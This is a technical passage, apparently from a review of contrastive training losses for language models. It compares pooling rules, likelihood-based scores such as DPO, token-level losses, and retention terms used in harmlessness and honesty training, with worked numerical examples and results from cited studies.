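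3. The program ranks all of these by their BLEU score against the reference translation.
4. Mean pooling gives one vector for the source and one for each candidate, and training reduces the ranking-margin loss together with cross-entropy.

In use, the model writes up to 12 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

α × cos(source, candidate) + (1 − α) × P(candidate given source).

An and colleagues set α to 0.5 in most of their translation tests. For Romanian to English with T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, ordinary training gave a BLEU score of 28.21. The contrastive versions scored as follows:

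| Loss | Other sentences only as contrasts | Model's own outputs added |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (InfoNCE) | 27.79 | 29.64 |
| Ranking-margin, ordinary decoding | 29.74 | 30.54 |
| Ranking-margin, similarity added at decoding | 29.86 | 30.91 |

Changing the loss and changing the negatives each helped, but the gains partly overlapped. The ranking loss alone added about 1.9 points when all the negatives came from other sentences, but only 0.9 when they included the model's own outputs. The full method also beat ordinary training by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the three other translation tests, where the softmax version with the same negatives gained at most 0.3.

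The vectors from the two losses also differed in how much they helped at decoding. In German-to-English tests, adding similarity improved the choice of translation after training with the ranking-margin loss, when α was between 0.3 and 0.7, but not after training with the softmax loss. This fits the formulas, since the softmax loss does not train the model to place a good candidate closer than a poor one unless the good one is the reference.

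The program ranked the candidates by BLEU, which was also the main test, so An and colleagues checked the results with BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained on human judgements. Romanian gained 2.7 points in BLEU but rose only from 0.272 to 0.281 in BLEURT. German gained 1.4 points in BLEU and rose from 0.137 to 0.167 in BLEURT. Part of the Romanian gain in BLEU may therefore come from closer word overlap with the reference rather than better translation.

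Human judgements were more favourable to CoNT. Two annotators ranked four versions of each of 60 German translations, including the human reference. CoNT had an average rank of 2.48, compared with 3.04 for the softmax trained only on other sentences and 3.29 for ordinary training. In summarisation, CoNT helped weaker models most. On BBC articles, it raised T5-small's score on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, from 36.1 to 39.7, but raised the score of PEGASUS, a much larger summarisation model, only from 47.2 to 47.8.

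CoNT can be slow to train, but An and colleagues found that stopping after 10,000 contrastive steps instead of 40,000 still gave 0.8 BLEU more than ordinary training on German.

The ranking-margin loss needs a graded score for every output. BLEU supplies one for translation, but safety datasets often label answers only as harmful or harmless. With two grades, every useful pair contains one harmless and one harmful answer, and the loss reduces to a sum of triplet losses. To also train on differences between harmful answers, a trainer needs a judge that can reliably identify the worse of two.

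### Scoring answers by likelihood

The softmax in the n-pair loss works with any score. Instead of comparing vectors, a trainer can score an answer y by how much more likely the model has become to write it:

r(y) = β [ log P(y) − log P₀(y) ].

P is the likelihood of the whole answer, given the prompt, under the model in training. P₀ is its likelihood under a frozen copy of the original, and β sets the scale, as 1/τ does for similarities. Putting these scores into the softmax gives

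L = −log [ exp(r⁺) / (exp(r⁺) + exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_K)) ].

With a single negative, this loss simplifies to log(1 + exp(r⁻ − r⁺)), which is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, and it is widely used to train chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. As before, the gradient raises the log-likelihood of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, both in proportion to β times the worse answer's softmax weight. Click, Zheng and colleagues' method, also compares likelihoods, but uses a margin and no frozen copy.

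A likelihood score acts directly on what the model writes, but it constrains the output less than it may seem to. In the following example, β = 0.1 and the harmful answer starts out much more likely than the harmless one.

| | Log-likelihood of harmless answer | Log-likelihood of harmful answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −40 | −30 | 0.69 |
| After a little training | −38 | −31 | 0.55 |
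| A possible later result | −45 | −60 | 0.08 |

In the second row the loss has fallen, but the harmful answer is still about 1,100 times as likely as the harmless one, because the loss measures change from the original model. In the last row the harmless answer is about 150 times less likely than it was at the start, but the loss is close to zero because the harmful answer's probability has fallen further. The lost probability has gone to other texts, which the loss does not score and which may be harmless, harmful or incoherent.

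A loss on vector similarity instead constrains how close a finished text's vector is to the vectors of other texts, so an n-pair loss on vectors could fall without changing any log-likelihood in this table. A likelihood loss doesn't control the vectors either, and Tang and Khanna address this gap in unlearning.

Vector losses may generalise better across wordings than likelihood losses, which is a reason to expect them to do better against disguised requests. Simko and colleagues reason that a harmful request can come in many formats while the model's internal representation of the idea stays similar. A likelihood loss trains on particular sequences of tokens, so its effect on a paraphrase or translation depends on how well that training generalises.

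The two kinds of score can also be used together. An and colleagues kept cross-entropy in the loss throughout, which directly trained the model to make the reference translation likely, and they used both scores again to choose the output. Chen and colleagues applied the n-pair loss to vectors alone, so their training did not directly push the model to make the harmless answer more likely.

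## Pooling token states into one sequence vector

The pooling rule sets the weight of each token's hidden state in the sequence vector, and therefore which states the loss acts on.

### Three pooling rules

Let v₁ to v_S be the hidden states of a text with S tokens, all from the same layer. The sequence vector h is

- v_S in last-token pooling
- (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_S) / S in mean pooling
- w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Sv_S in position-weighted mean pooling, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + S).

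For a text of three tokens, the position weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Last-token pooling suits the causal mask because only the final state can reflect the whole text, but it discards the other states. Mean pooling includes every state, but it gives the first, which depends on a single token, as much weight as the last. Position-weighted pooling weights each state in proportion to the number of tokens it can depend on.

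### How much gradient each position receives

All three rules are weighted averages. Last-token pooling gives the final state a weight of 1 and the rest 0. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, then by the chain rule the direct gradient with respect to vᵢ is wᵢg. The weight changes only the gradient's size, not its direction. Mean pooling weights all states equally, so it gives the state at a comma the same direct gradient as the state at a dangerous instruction.

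The direct gradient reaches only the layer the trainer takes the states from. The model computed each of those states partly by attending to earlier positions in the layer below, so some of the gradient flows back to those positions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. For a text of ten tokens, the shares are as follows.

| | Last token, direct | Last five tokens, direct | First token, through attention | Last token, through attention |
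|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token pooling | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean pooling | 10% | 50% | 29.3% | 1% |
| Position-weighted mean pooling | 18.2% | 72.7% | 18.2% | 1.8% |

Under mean pooling, the first token gets the largest share through attention because all ten pooled states attend to it, while only the final state attends to the last token. Real attention weights are far from equal, so these figures only illustrate that a position with no direct gradient can still receive a good deal of gradient indirectly. The same model weights compute the states at every position, so an update driven by the last token also changes the other states.

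In a text of 100 tokens, the last token's direct share of the sequence vector is 100% with last-token pooling, 1% with mean pooling and 2% with position weighting. In a text of S tokens, position weighting gives the last token 2S / (S + 1) times its share under mean pooling, which is 1.5 times for three tokens and close to twice for a long text. Position weighting also gives the second half of a long text about three quarters of the total weight.

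### What each choice tends to control

In a generative model, the final-layer state at the last token of a prompt produces the scores for the first token of the response. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a classifier that uses these scores. The prompt labels the possible answers A, B, C and so on, and the classifier multiplies the last token's state by the unembedding rows for those letters, which gives the same scores the model would use to write a letter next. A chat model scores "Sorry" and "Sure" the same way, so a loss on this state directly affects whether the response opens with a refusal.

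In a chat model, the last token of the prompt usually belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so pooling at the user's final word gives a different state. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the last prompt token leads into the reasoning, and any refusal comes later. The prompts in Rastogi's study avoid this by including an empty reasoning block before the point where the classifier takes the state.

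The model uses the final-layer state of a response's last token only to predict what follows the response, which is usually an end marker. No other position uses that state, so a loss on it can change the words of the response only through lower layers and shared weights.

An average over the response includes nearly all the states that select its words. It omits only the last state of the prompt, which selects the first word. Position weighting also gives little weight to the words just after the first. If a 100-token answer opens with a five-token apology, those five tokens get 5% of the weight in mean pooling but 0.3% with position weighting.

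| States in the sequence vector | What they tend to control | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | How the answer opens, including whether it refuses | The link to the first word follows from the model's design; training on prompts tests the effect on refusals |
| Last token of the response | What follows the response | Follows from the model's design at the final layer; the wider effect is inferred |
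| Equal average over the response | Content throughout the response | Inferred from the gradient shares |
| Position-weighted average over the response | Content towards the end | The weights are exact; the effect on the text is inferred |

Researchers could test the last two rows directly by training models with different pooling rules, then scoring the beginning, middle and end of each response separately. A harmless rate for whole responses can't show which part changed.

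### Chen and colleagues' comparison

Chen and colleagues compared the three rules by using their n-pair loss to train OPT and GPT-Neo at three sizes each (125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters). Position weighting did best, mean pooling came second, and last-token pooling did worst.

The comparison uses six measures. Three are harmless rates, which measure how often the model answers harmlessly. They cover the prompts used in training, prompts that the original model already answered harmlessly, and prompts that drew harmful answers but were left out of training. The fourth is average accuracy on nine tests of general ability. The other two are weighted averages of a harmless rate (0.2) and that accuracy (0.8), so they add no new information.

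This is the most relevant evidence on pooling because it measures what the trained models write, but it is narrow. Chen and colleagues compared pooling rules using only one loss and one training set, on small, old models. They do not report how much the scores vary between runs or whether they chose the learning rate separately for each rule. A rule that suits the shared settings would score higher even if another rule could match it under different settings.

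For the OPT models, changing the pooling rule probably also changed the effective temperature. Chen and colleagues compared these models' vectors by dot product, which depends on length, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. If ten hidden states each have length 20 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.2, their mean has length 10.6. The dot product of two such means is at most 112, while that of two last-token vectors can reach 400. Last-token pooling would then concentrate the loss much more sharply on the closest negatives. This can't explain the whole ranking, because Chen and colleagues used cosine similarity for GPT-Neo, which doesn't depend on length.

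The comparison also doesn't separate two possible reasons why last-token pooling did poorly. The final state may summarise the response poorly, or it may summarise it well but have little influence on the words. Chen and colleagues argue that some of the meaning is lost by the time the model reaches the final token, which would support the first explanation. The second fits their results equally well, since they took the states from the final layer.

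### Evidence from embedding models

Chen and colleagues took position weighting from research on embeddings, where the sequence vector is the intended output. Muennighoff (2022) introduced it in *SGPT* as a way to use decoder-only models for search. He trained GPT-Neo models with a contrastive loss and tested whether texts with similar meanings had similar vectors. The 125-million-parameter model scored 51.1 with position weighting and 50.8 with mean pooling. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 54.2 and 53.0 respectively. Before contrastive training, the larger model scored 40.8 with position weighting, 40.7 with mean pooling and 34.4 with the last token alone.

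Position weighting therefore has only a small advantage over equal weights, and almost none in the untrained model. Its advantage over last-token pooling is much larger. On five search collections, the small model scored 0.315 with position weighting and 0.208 with last-token pooling, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In both versions, Muennighoff put square brackets around queries and curly brackets around documents, so the final token was always a bracket.

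However, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Causal2Vec* that last-token pooling has since become more common in embedding models that keep the causal mask. They cite earlier studies in which last-token pooling beat both equal and position-weighted averages, but did not repeat the comparison. Rastogi gives a current example, Qwen3 Embedding, which keeps the mask and uses the last token's state.

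The amount and kind of training may explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on about 1.5 million examples and appended the same end-of-sequence token to every text. A model can learn to represent the meaning of a whole text at a token that always marks its end. Chen and colleagues trained on 500 prompts for three epochs, which gives a model far less opportunity to learn this.

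Even after heavy training, last-token pooling produces a vector that depends too much on the end of the text. Lin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with last-token pooling, then appended irrelevant text to its inputs. Its average score over 30 tasks fell from 64.8 to 58.7. Their method first runs the text through a small encoder without a causal mask and places the resulting vector near the start of the input. It then joins the hidden state at that position to the one at the end. In the same test, its score fell less, from 65.9 to 61.0.

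Other embedding methods remove the causal mask so that every state can reflect the whole text. Lin and colleagues found that this lowered performance for most of the models they tried, but not Mistral-7B. Removing the mask is also unsuitable when the same model must still write text, because later tokens don't exist yet when the model chooses the next one. ECHO keeps the mask and feeds in the text twice, so that tokens in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy, but this doubles the length of the input.

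### Averages over generated text

These embedding models all represent text supplied to them. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, studied the hidden states that a model computes while it writes. They gave Qwen3-14B, without further training, 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene, generating 128 tokens per caption. They then checked whether captions of similar-looking images had similar vectors, using a separate vision model to measure image similarity.

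The alignment score is 1 if the two models arrange the captions and images in the same way and around 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. An equal average over the generated tokens scored 0.411, higher than taking the largest value in each entry of the vectors (0.351) or using the best single position (0.291).

Averaging the states of the prompt tokens gave no such benefit. It scored 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the causal mask, since early prompt tokens lack information that later ones have. Generated tokens come after the complete prompt, so they can all attend to the caption.

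The advantage of averaging disappeared when Wang and colleagues shuffled the pairs of captions and images, so removing random noise doesn't alone account for it. They also divided each generated text into thirds and tried different weights for them. Mixtures of all three scored higher than any third alone, which suggests that the parts carry different information.

These results favour averages over last-token pooling for a response, but not position weighting over equal weights. In a test that used captions to find others with similar images, the average over generated text recovered 12.1% of the ten closest matches, and the last generated token recovered 2.9%. That token was the 128th, often in the middle of a sentence, so the comparison is weak evidence about the last token of a finished answer.

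The model that wrote a text can also affect the text's average vector. When Qwen3 processed descriptions written by OLMo3, a smaller model, adding more tokens to the average first raised the alignment score and then lowered it. Wang and colleagues suggest that later tokens contradicted information Qwen3 had learned. In one case, OLMo3 placed a Dublin power station in Ontario. OLMo3 formed better vectors from Qwen3's descriptions than from its own, so text from another model doesn't always produce worse vectors.

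This matters for Chen and colleagues' method, in which the anchor is the model's own response and the positive and negatives come from elsewhere. Part of the distance between the averages of these texts may reflect who wrote each one rather than whether it is harmful. No experiment has measured how large that part is.

### A good summary may be a poor point of control

Embedding research measures how much information a vector contains, not what happens to a model's text when the vector moves.

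The model never uses the average of its hidden states when it generates text. Wang and colleagues note that an average can't be fed back into the model to continue the text, probably because it is unlike any state that occurs during generation. They describe such averages as probes of the model's internal state.

A loss on the mean also only weakly constrains the individual states. To move the mean of 100 states by one unit, training can move every state by one unit in the same direction or a single state by 100 units. It can also move mainly the states where the next word is nearly certain. After "the United States of", for example, a hidden state can change a lot before "America" stops being the most likely next word.

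Whether a response is harmful may depend on only a few token states. Suppose a 100-token reply becomes harmful when the model writes "then" instead of "never". Mean pooling gives the state that produced "then" 1% of the weight, the same as a state that produced a comma. Minimizing the loss can bring the average close to that of a harmless answer while hardly changing the relative probabilities of "then" and "never".

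Wang and colleagues found that prompt states represented the captions less well than the average of generated states did. But the model uses the last prompt token's state to choose the first word of its response, so even a small change to that state can alter how the response begins.

The embedding results can't show which pooling rule a trainer should use. Only Chen and colleagues compare the rules by their effect on generated text, and that effect also depends on the layer used.

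### Losses that need no pooling

A loss can also compare hidden states token by token, so that each state receives a gradient in its own direction. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, used such a loss to reduce repetition. They found that GPT-2's final hidden states for different tokens in a sentence had cosine similarities above 0.95, and argued that such similar states lead the model to repeat itself.

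Their method, SimCTG, adds a margin loss to ordinary cross-entropy. For each pair of different positions in a text, the added loss is

max(0, ρ − 1 + cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)),

where ρ is the margin. The formula has the shape of a triplet loss in which each token is its own positive, with a similarity of exactly 1. The loss therefore pulls nothing together and only pushes states apart. With a margin of 0.5, two states with a similarity of 0.95 have a loss of 0.45, which falls to zero when their similarity reaches 0.5.

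Su and colleagues also changed how the system chooses words. Contrastive search takes the few most likely next tokens and scores each one as

(1 − α) × its probability − α × its highest cosine similarity to any earlier token.

The experiments used an α of 0.6 and eight candidate tokens. The second term of the scoring function lowers a candidate's score if its hidden state is close to that of a token already in the text.

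They fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, both with and without the added loss. The diversity score in the table falls towards 0 as a text repeats more two-, three- and four-word sequences. Human-written text scored 0.95.

| Training | Perplexity on real text | Diversity, always the most likely token | Diversity, contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 24.32 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
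| SimCTG | 23.82 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The loss on hidden states made the model slightly better at predicting real text but barely reduced repetition under ordinary decoding. Nearly all the benefit appeared when the decoding rule used the hidden states directly. Human raters also saw this benefit, giving text from contrastive search an average coherence score of 3.25 after SimCTG training and 2.78 without it, compared with 3.70 for human text.

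Su and Collier soon qualified this result in a follow-up study of off-the-shelf models in 16 languages. They found that hidden states crowded into a narrow range of directions only in the small and medium English GPT-2 models, and that contrastive search worked well on many other models without SimCTG training. The original experiment had therefore used one of the few models that needed the extra loss.

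*CONTRACLM* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the pattern depends on the kind of text. In GPT-2, the problem disappeared at 774 million parameters, but CodeGen, a family of models trained on program code, had it at every size tested. The method replaces the fixed margin with a softmax at a temperature of 0.05. In the token-level term, the positive is the same token's state from a second pass with different dropout, and the negatives are the other tokens in the text. A sequence-level term applies the same contrast to whole texts in a batch.

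Jain and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and measured how well the similarity of its vectors matched human similarity ratings for pairs of sentences, where a perfect match would score 100.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 31.48 |
| Further cross-entropy training only | 27.83 |
| SimCTG | 36.19 |
| Sequence-level term added | 37.04 |
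| Token-level term added | 42.03 |
| Both terms added | 45.32 |

The token-level term improved the measurement of sentence similarity more than the sequence-level term, which compares whole sentences. Jain and colleagues' examples suggest that without the token-level term, the vectors depended too much on shared words. Human raters ranked "a woman is stabbing a potato with a fork" and the same sentence with "puncturing" instead of "stabbing" as the 40th most similar pair. The pair ranked 501st with the model trained on only the sequence-level term and 251st with the model trained on both terms.

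The training also had some effect on generated output. Jain and colleagues report a 9% relative rise in the share of programming problems the code model solved at its first attempt. For ordinary text, perplexity rose slightly, which they describe as a trade-off between predicting words and separating hidden states.

Neither token-level loss can make a response harmless as it stands, because spreading states apart doesn't favour any kind of content. Comparing a harmful answer with a harmless one token by token also requires deciding which tokens correspond, and answers with different wording have no natural matching. Pooling avoids this problem by reducing each answer to a single vector.

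Comparing a model with a frozen copy of itself also avoids pooling, because both copies read the same text and the loss can average the distances between matching states. This is a stricter test than comparing two averaged vectors. If one state moves by 3 units and another moves by 3 in the opposite direction, the average distance is 3, but the average of the two states doesn't change, so a retention term on pooled vectors would miss both changes.

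### Padding, prompts and length

Texts in the same batch usually differ in length, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the average must leave out. If the average includes 30 padding tokens after a ten-token answer, the answer gets only 25% of the weight in mean pooling and 6.7% with position weighting. If last-token pooling doesn't skip the padding, it uses the state of a padding token and gives the answer's tokens no weight.

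Padding placed before the text causes a subtler error. If the program excludes the padding from the average but still counts positions from the start of the padding, the ten real tokens are numbered 31 to 40. The last one then gets 11.3% of the weight instead of 18.2%, so the result is close to an ordinary mean.

The model has to read the prompt for the response's states to reflect it, but the average can still cover the response alone. If the average covers both a 40-token prompt and a 60-token response, the prompt gets 40% of the weight with mean pooling and 16.2% with position weighting. Because of the causal mask, two different answers to the same prompt have identical hidden states at every prompt position, apart from any effect of dropout. Including these shared states makes the sequence vectors more alike but adds no information about the answers.

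Suppose two answers to the same prompt have nothing in common, and the average of the prompt states has the same norm as the average of each answer's states but points in an unrelated direction. The two sequence vectors would still have a cosine similarity of 0.31 with mean pooling and 0.04 with position weighting. Chen and colleagues do not say whether their averages include prompt or padding tokens. If they include prompt tokens, position weighting may have done better than mean pooling in their tests partly because it reduces the prompt's influence.

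Length alone can also change the similarity of two averages. Averaging over a longer text cancels more of the differences between individual states, so what all texts share makes up more of the result. If two states have a cosine similarity of 0.2 when they come from the same text and 0.1 when they come from different texts, the averages of two ten-token texts have a similarity of 0.36, and those of two 200-token texts have a similarity of 0.49. When harmful answers tend to be longer than harmless ones, the loss can depend on length instead of content.

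Finally, in many decoder-only models, the first token's hidden state has a very large norm, especially in the middle layers. Because of the causal mask, this state depends only on the first token, so it is the same for every text that begins with the same start marker. Suppose its norm is 1,000, and the average of the other 99 states in a text has a norm of about 5. With mean pooling, the first state contributes a vector of norm 10, and two otherwise unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Position weighting reduces the contribution to 0.2 and the similarity to almost zero.

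A trainer can prevent this by leaving out the first token or by scaling every state to the same length before averaging. Averaging over the response alone also excludes the first token, provided that the response follows a prompt. If the program processes the harmless and harmful answers without their prompt, each answer begins with its own first-token state. Wang and colleagues guarded against extreme values by capping the largest entries of each vector at the 95th percentile before comparing vectors.

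## How a change in the vector reaches the output

A contrastive loss changes a model's hidden states, which the unembedding matrix turns into token scores. When the loss acts on the final layer, this matrix is almost the only step between the hidden states and the scores, so it is easy to calculate how a small change in a hidden state affects the scores.

### From the sequence vector to token scores

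Most models normalise the final-layer hidden state, rescaling it to a standard length, before they score tokens. Let vₜ be the state at position t after this step, and let uₖ be the unembedding row for token k. The score for k as the next token is uₖ · vₜ. If a trainer pools the states from before normalisation, a change only in a state's length has almost no effect on the scores.

Pooling passes the state vₜ the gradient wₜg, where g is the gradient for the sequence vector and wₜ the pooling weight of position t. A small step of size η against the gradient therefore changes the state by −ηwₜg. The score for token k at position t changes by

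−η × wₜ × (uₖ · g).

Suppose a two-token text has position weights of 1/3 and 2/3, g is (3, −3) and η is 0.1. Suppose also that the row for "then" is (2, 0) and the row for "never" is (0, 1). The score for "then" falls by 0.2 at the first position and 0.4 at the second, while the score for "never" rises by 0.1 and 0.2. The odds of "never" against "then" therefore rise by 35% at the first position and 82% at the second.

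With dot products, an n-pair step adds some of the positive's vector and subtracts some of the negatives' weighted average. The dot product of uₖ with the positive's vector is the pooled average of the model's scores for token k over the harmless answer. A step therefore raises the scores of tokens that average higher over the harmless answer than over the harmful ones. It raises them at every position, because only wₜ varies with position. If "sorry" is one of these tokens, its score rises after "of the" as well as after "I'm".

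This is only a first approximation, because training changes states indirectly, through the weights. Each weight affects every position in every text, so a state's actual movement also depends on the gradients at other positions, in the positive and negative examples, and in the rest of the batch.

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) studied this link by comparing language models before and after conversion to embedding models. They multiplied the sequence vectors by the original model's unembedding matrix, which gives the pooled average of the token scores. For a sentence about the release of a video game, the top tokens were mostly words such as "and" and "the" in the original models, but included "game" and "November" in the embedding models. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) reports a similar shift from generic words to content words after contrastive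 training, and *Text2Token* (2025) reports one after training a model to predict a text's key tokens.

In most of the contrastively trained models that Nie and colleagues studied, the vectors changed mainly along their first principal component, the direction that accounts for the largest part of the original vectors. This direction contributes mostly to the scores of tokens with little meaning. Subtracting a fixed amount of it from GPT-Neo's vectors, without any training, was enough to give content words the highest scores.

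This shift does not harm an embedding model, but a generative model must often produce words like "and" and "the". A contrastive loss that shifted a generative model's states in the same way could damage its grammar, though Nie and colleagues did not test generated text. GritLM, which trained on next-token prediction alongside the contrastive loss, moved only slightly in this direction. Nie and colleagues suggest that the combined training explains the difference, but GritLM also used different data from the other models.

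### Where the link can break

Different sets of hidden states can produce the same sequence vector. Suppose the vector is a weighted sum of two hidden states, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Adding (2, 0) to the first state raises the vector's first entry by 2/3, and subtracting (1, 0) from the second lowers it by 2/3, so the vector and the loss stay the same. But a token with the row (1, 0) now scores 2 points higher at the first position, which multiplies its odds against a token with an unchanged score by 7.4. At the second position it scores 1 point lower, which cuts those odds by 63%.

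In a longer text, the final-layer states can change in far more ways without changing the sequence vector. If each state has 4,096 numbers, a 100-token text has 409,600 in its final layer, and the sequence vector fixes only 4,096 combinations of them. The direct gradient doesn't push the states in the remaining directions, but changes in the shared weights can move them in those directions without affecting the loss.

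The vector can also move in directions that barely affect token scores. Suppose training turns a state from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 4), and two candidate tokens have the rows (2, 0.01, 0.02) and (1, 0.02, 0.01). The old and new states have a cosine similarity of 0.36, which is a large change for a loss based on that measure. But the first token's score goes from 6.04 to 6.08 and the second's from 3.08 to 3.04, so the odds between them change by only 8%. This may be why the token-level loss of Su and colleagues barely reduced repetition under ordinary decoding.

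Finally, training on given text may not carry over to text that the model generates. Each hidden state depends on all the words before it, and the loss covers only the states for the training texts. In the earlier example about a partner's messages, training might raise "home" over "asleep" after the words "Wait until she's". A response that opens with "First, find out her passcode" never reaches those words. The shared weights may still change how it continues, but the loss doesn't measure this. The chance of leaving familiar contexts also grows with the length of the response. If each generated token has a 2% chance of leading to a context unlike any in training, about 87% of 100-token responses will reach one.

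### Final and intermediate layers

When the loss acts on an intermediate layer, the resulting change in the hidden state affects the output scores through the later layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, so part of the change passes straight through to the final state. The later layers also compute different outputs from the changed states, and this part of the effect varies from text to text. Attention carries the change to later positions, so changing a state in the prompt can affect every word of the response.

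| | Loss at the final layer | Loss at an intermediate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that receive its gradient | All | Those up to the chosen layer |
| Scores affected by moving one state | Those at the same position | Those at the same and all later positions |
| What turns the movement into scores | Normalisation and the unembedding matrix | All the remaining layers as well |

A contrastive loss computed at an intermediate layer gives no gradient to the later layers, because the sequence vector doesn't depend on them. Freezing those layers (excluding their weights from training) therefore makes no difference to the contrastive loss, but it does matter when another part of the training loss depends on them.

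Lu and colleagues applied their contrastive loss about halfway up each model, at layer 13 or 15. They froze everything above that layer and added a next-token loss with a weight of 0.001. Without freezing, only the next-token loss would have trained the later layers, and because Adam rescales gradients, they would have trained almost as fast as with a weight of 1.

Frozen layers process a given state as they did before. If the contrastive loss moves a state in a direction that these layers already respond to, the output changes. Otherwise, the output may stay the same, or the unfamiliar state may lead to incoherent text. Lu and colleagues follow the contrastive stage with ordinary training on refusals, instead of relying on the frozen layers alone to change the model's behaviour. They do this so that the model can learn different responses to prompts whose states are now farther apart.

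They chose a middle layer because they expected a shallow layer to have too little effect on how the model separates prompts, and a deep layer to change too many weights and harm general ability. They did not test other layers. Tang and Khanna preferred late layers, but their method had a different aim, so neither study shows which layer is best in general.

### Limiting changes on ordinary text

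One way to preserve ordinary behaviour is to penalise movement away from the original hidden states. For ordinary text, circuit breaking's penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the trained model's states and the frozen copy's. This protects the model's computation at the chosen layer, but it penalises movement in every direction equally. In the three-number example above, turning the state adds 32 to the penalty and changes the odds by 8%. Increasing its first entry by 1 adds only 1 to the penalty but multiplies the odds by 2.7.

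Simko and colleagues use a triplet loss that requires an ordinary text's new state to be closer to its original state than to the average harmful state, by a set margin. If the new state is 2,000 units from the harmful average and the margin is 500, it can be up to 1,500 units from its original state before the loss has any effect. They argue that the states don't all have to match the originals as long as the top token scores on ordinary text do, and they add a separate term for the output.

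That term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities. For every token, the program takes the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the token's original probability. If the probabilities of three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.027.

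The KL divergence term limits changes to the model's next-token probabilities after each piece of sample text, but lets the states change in ways that don't affect the scores. It does little to stop unlikely tokens from becoming more common. If one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the others shrink in proportion, the divergence is below 0.01. If this happens at every position, the chance that the token appears somewhere in a 100-token text rises from 1% to 63%.

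An ordinary next-token loss needs no copy of the original model. It preserves the model's ability to predict the sample texts, but it rewards only the token that comes next in the text, so it can shift the model towards the style of those texts and away from other habits the developer wanted to keep.

The weight on the next-token loss also matters. Lu and colleagues set this weight to 0.001, so a fall of 0.01 in the contrastive loss outweighs any rise of less than 10 in the next-token loss. A rise of 10 would make the correct tokens about 22,000 times less likely. Lu and colleagues say their method does not explicitly preserve the model's knowledge, and that they expected a slight loss of it.

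Freezing layers keeps their weights fixed and reduces the compute needed for training. Their outputs can still change, because the states they receive from the trained layers can change.

Chen and colleagues used no retention term and froze no layers. The main limits on change were a learning rate of 0.000002 and a short training run. With 500 examples, three epochs and batches of ten, a run made 150 updates. They do not name their optimiser, but if it was Adam, which moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update, no weight could have moved much more than 0.0003. Their largest models used batches of two, so they made 750 updates and their weights could move about five times as far. A small learning rate slows all changes alike, including the intended ones, and does not protect any particular behaviour.

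### Training on the end of the prompt

The last state of a prompt determines the first word of the response, so a trainer might be able to change a model's behaviour without using any responses. Clark (2026) tried this with honesty in *AntiPaSTO*, using 800 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest" before the same question. The model generates no answers during training.

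Clark reasons that because the two prompts would lead to different answers, the difference between their final states must reflect whatever selects the answer. The paper describes using only the last token's state, but its pseudocode averages over tokens, so anyone repeating the work needs to check the code.

Training adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the original ones and can be set to −1, 0 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as before. The main loss is computed at about 90% of the model's depth and measures how the −1 and 1 settings each shift the difference between the honest and dishonest states. It multiplies the two shifts' cosine similarities to the original difference. Similarities of 0.8 and −0.7 give −0.56, which lowers the loss, while two shifts in the same direction give a positive product, which raises it.

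Two more terms constrain the output directly. One penalises the adapter unless its two settings change the model's preferences in opposite directions. The other limits the total variation, which is the share of next-token probability that moves from some tokens to others. The limit is

0.3 × √(H + 0.1),

where H is the entropy of the original probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. When the next token is certain, the penalty begins once 9.5% of the probability has moved. At an entropy of 2, it begins at 43%. Clark prefers this to KL divergence, which allows cheap changes to many unlikely tokens, but a single token's rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 would be well within these limits too.

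After training, Clark used a small validation set to find which setting makes the model more honest, then tested the adapters on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. Another 40 control questions, on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, covered answers the adapter was not meant to affect. The steering score rewards intended changes and penalises changes in the wrong direction or to control answers. The results for Gemma-3-1B, which has one billion parameters, were as follows.

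| Method | Steering score | Honesty answers changed | Changed in the wrong direction | Control answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompt to be honest or dishonest | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Prompt written by another language model | 13.0 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Fixed vector added to hidden states | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

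Training on prompts alone changed the model's choices, mostly in the intended direction, even though the dilemmas were very different from the training prompts. But it changed a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers, so the adapter affected much more than honesty.

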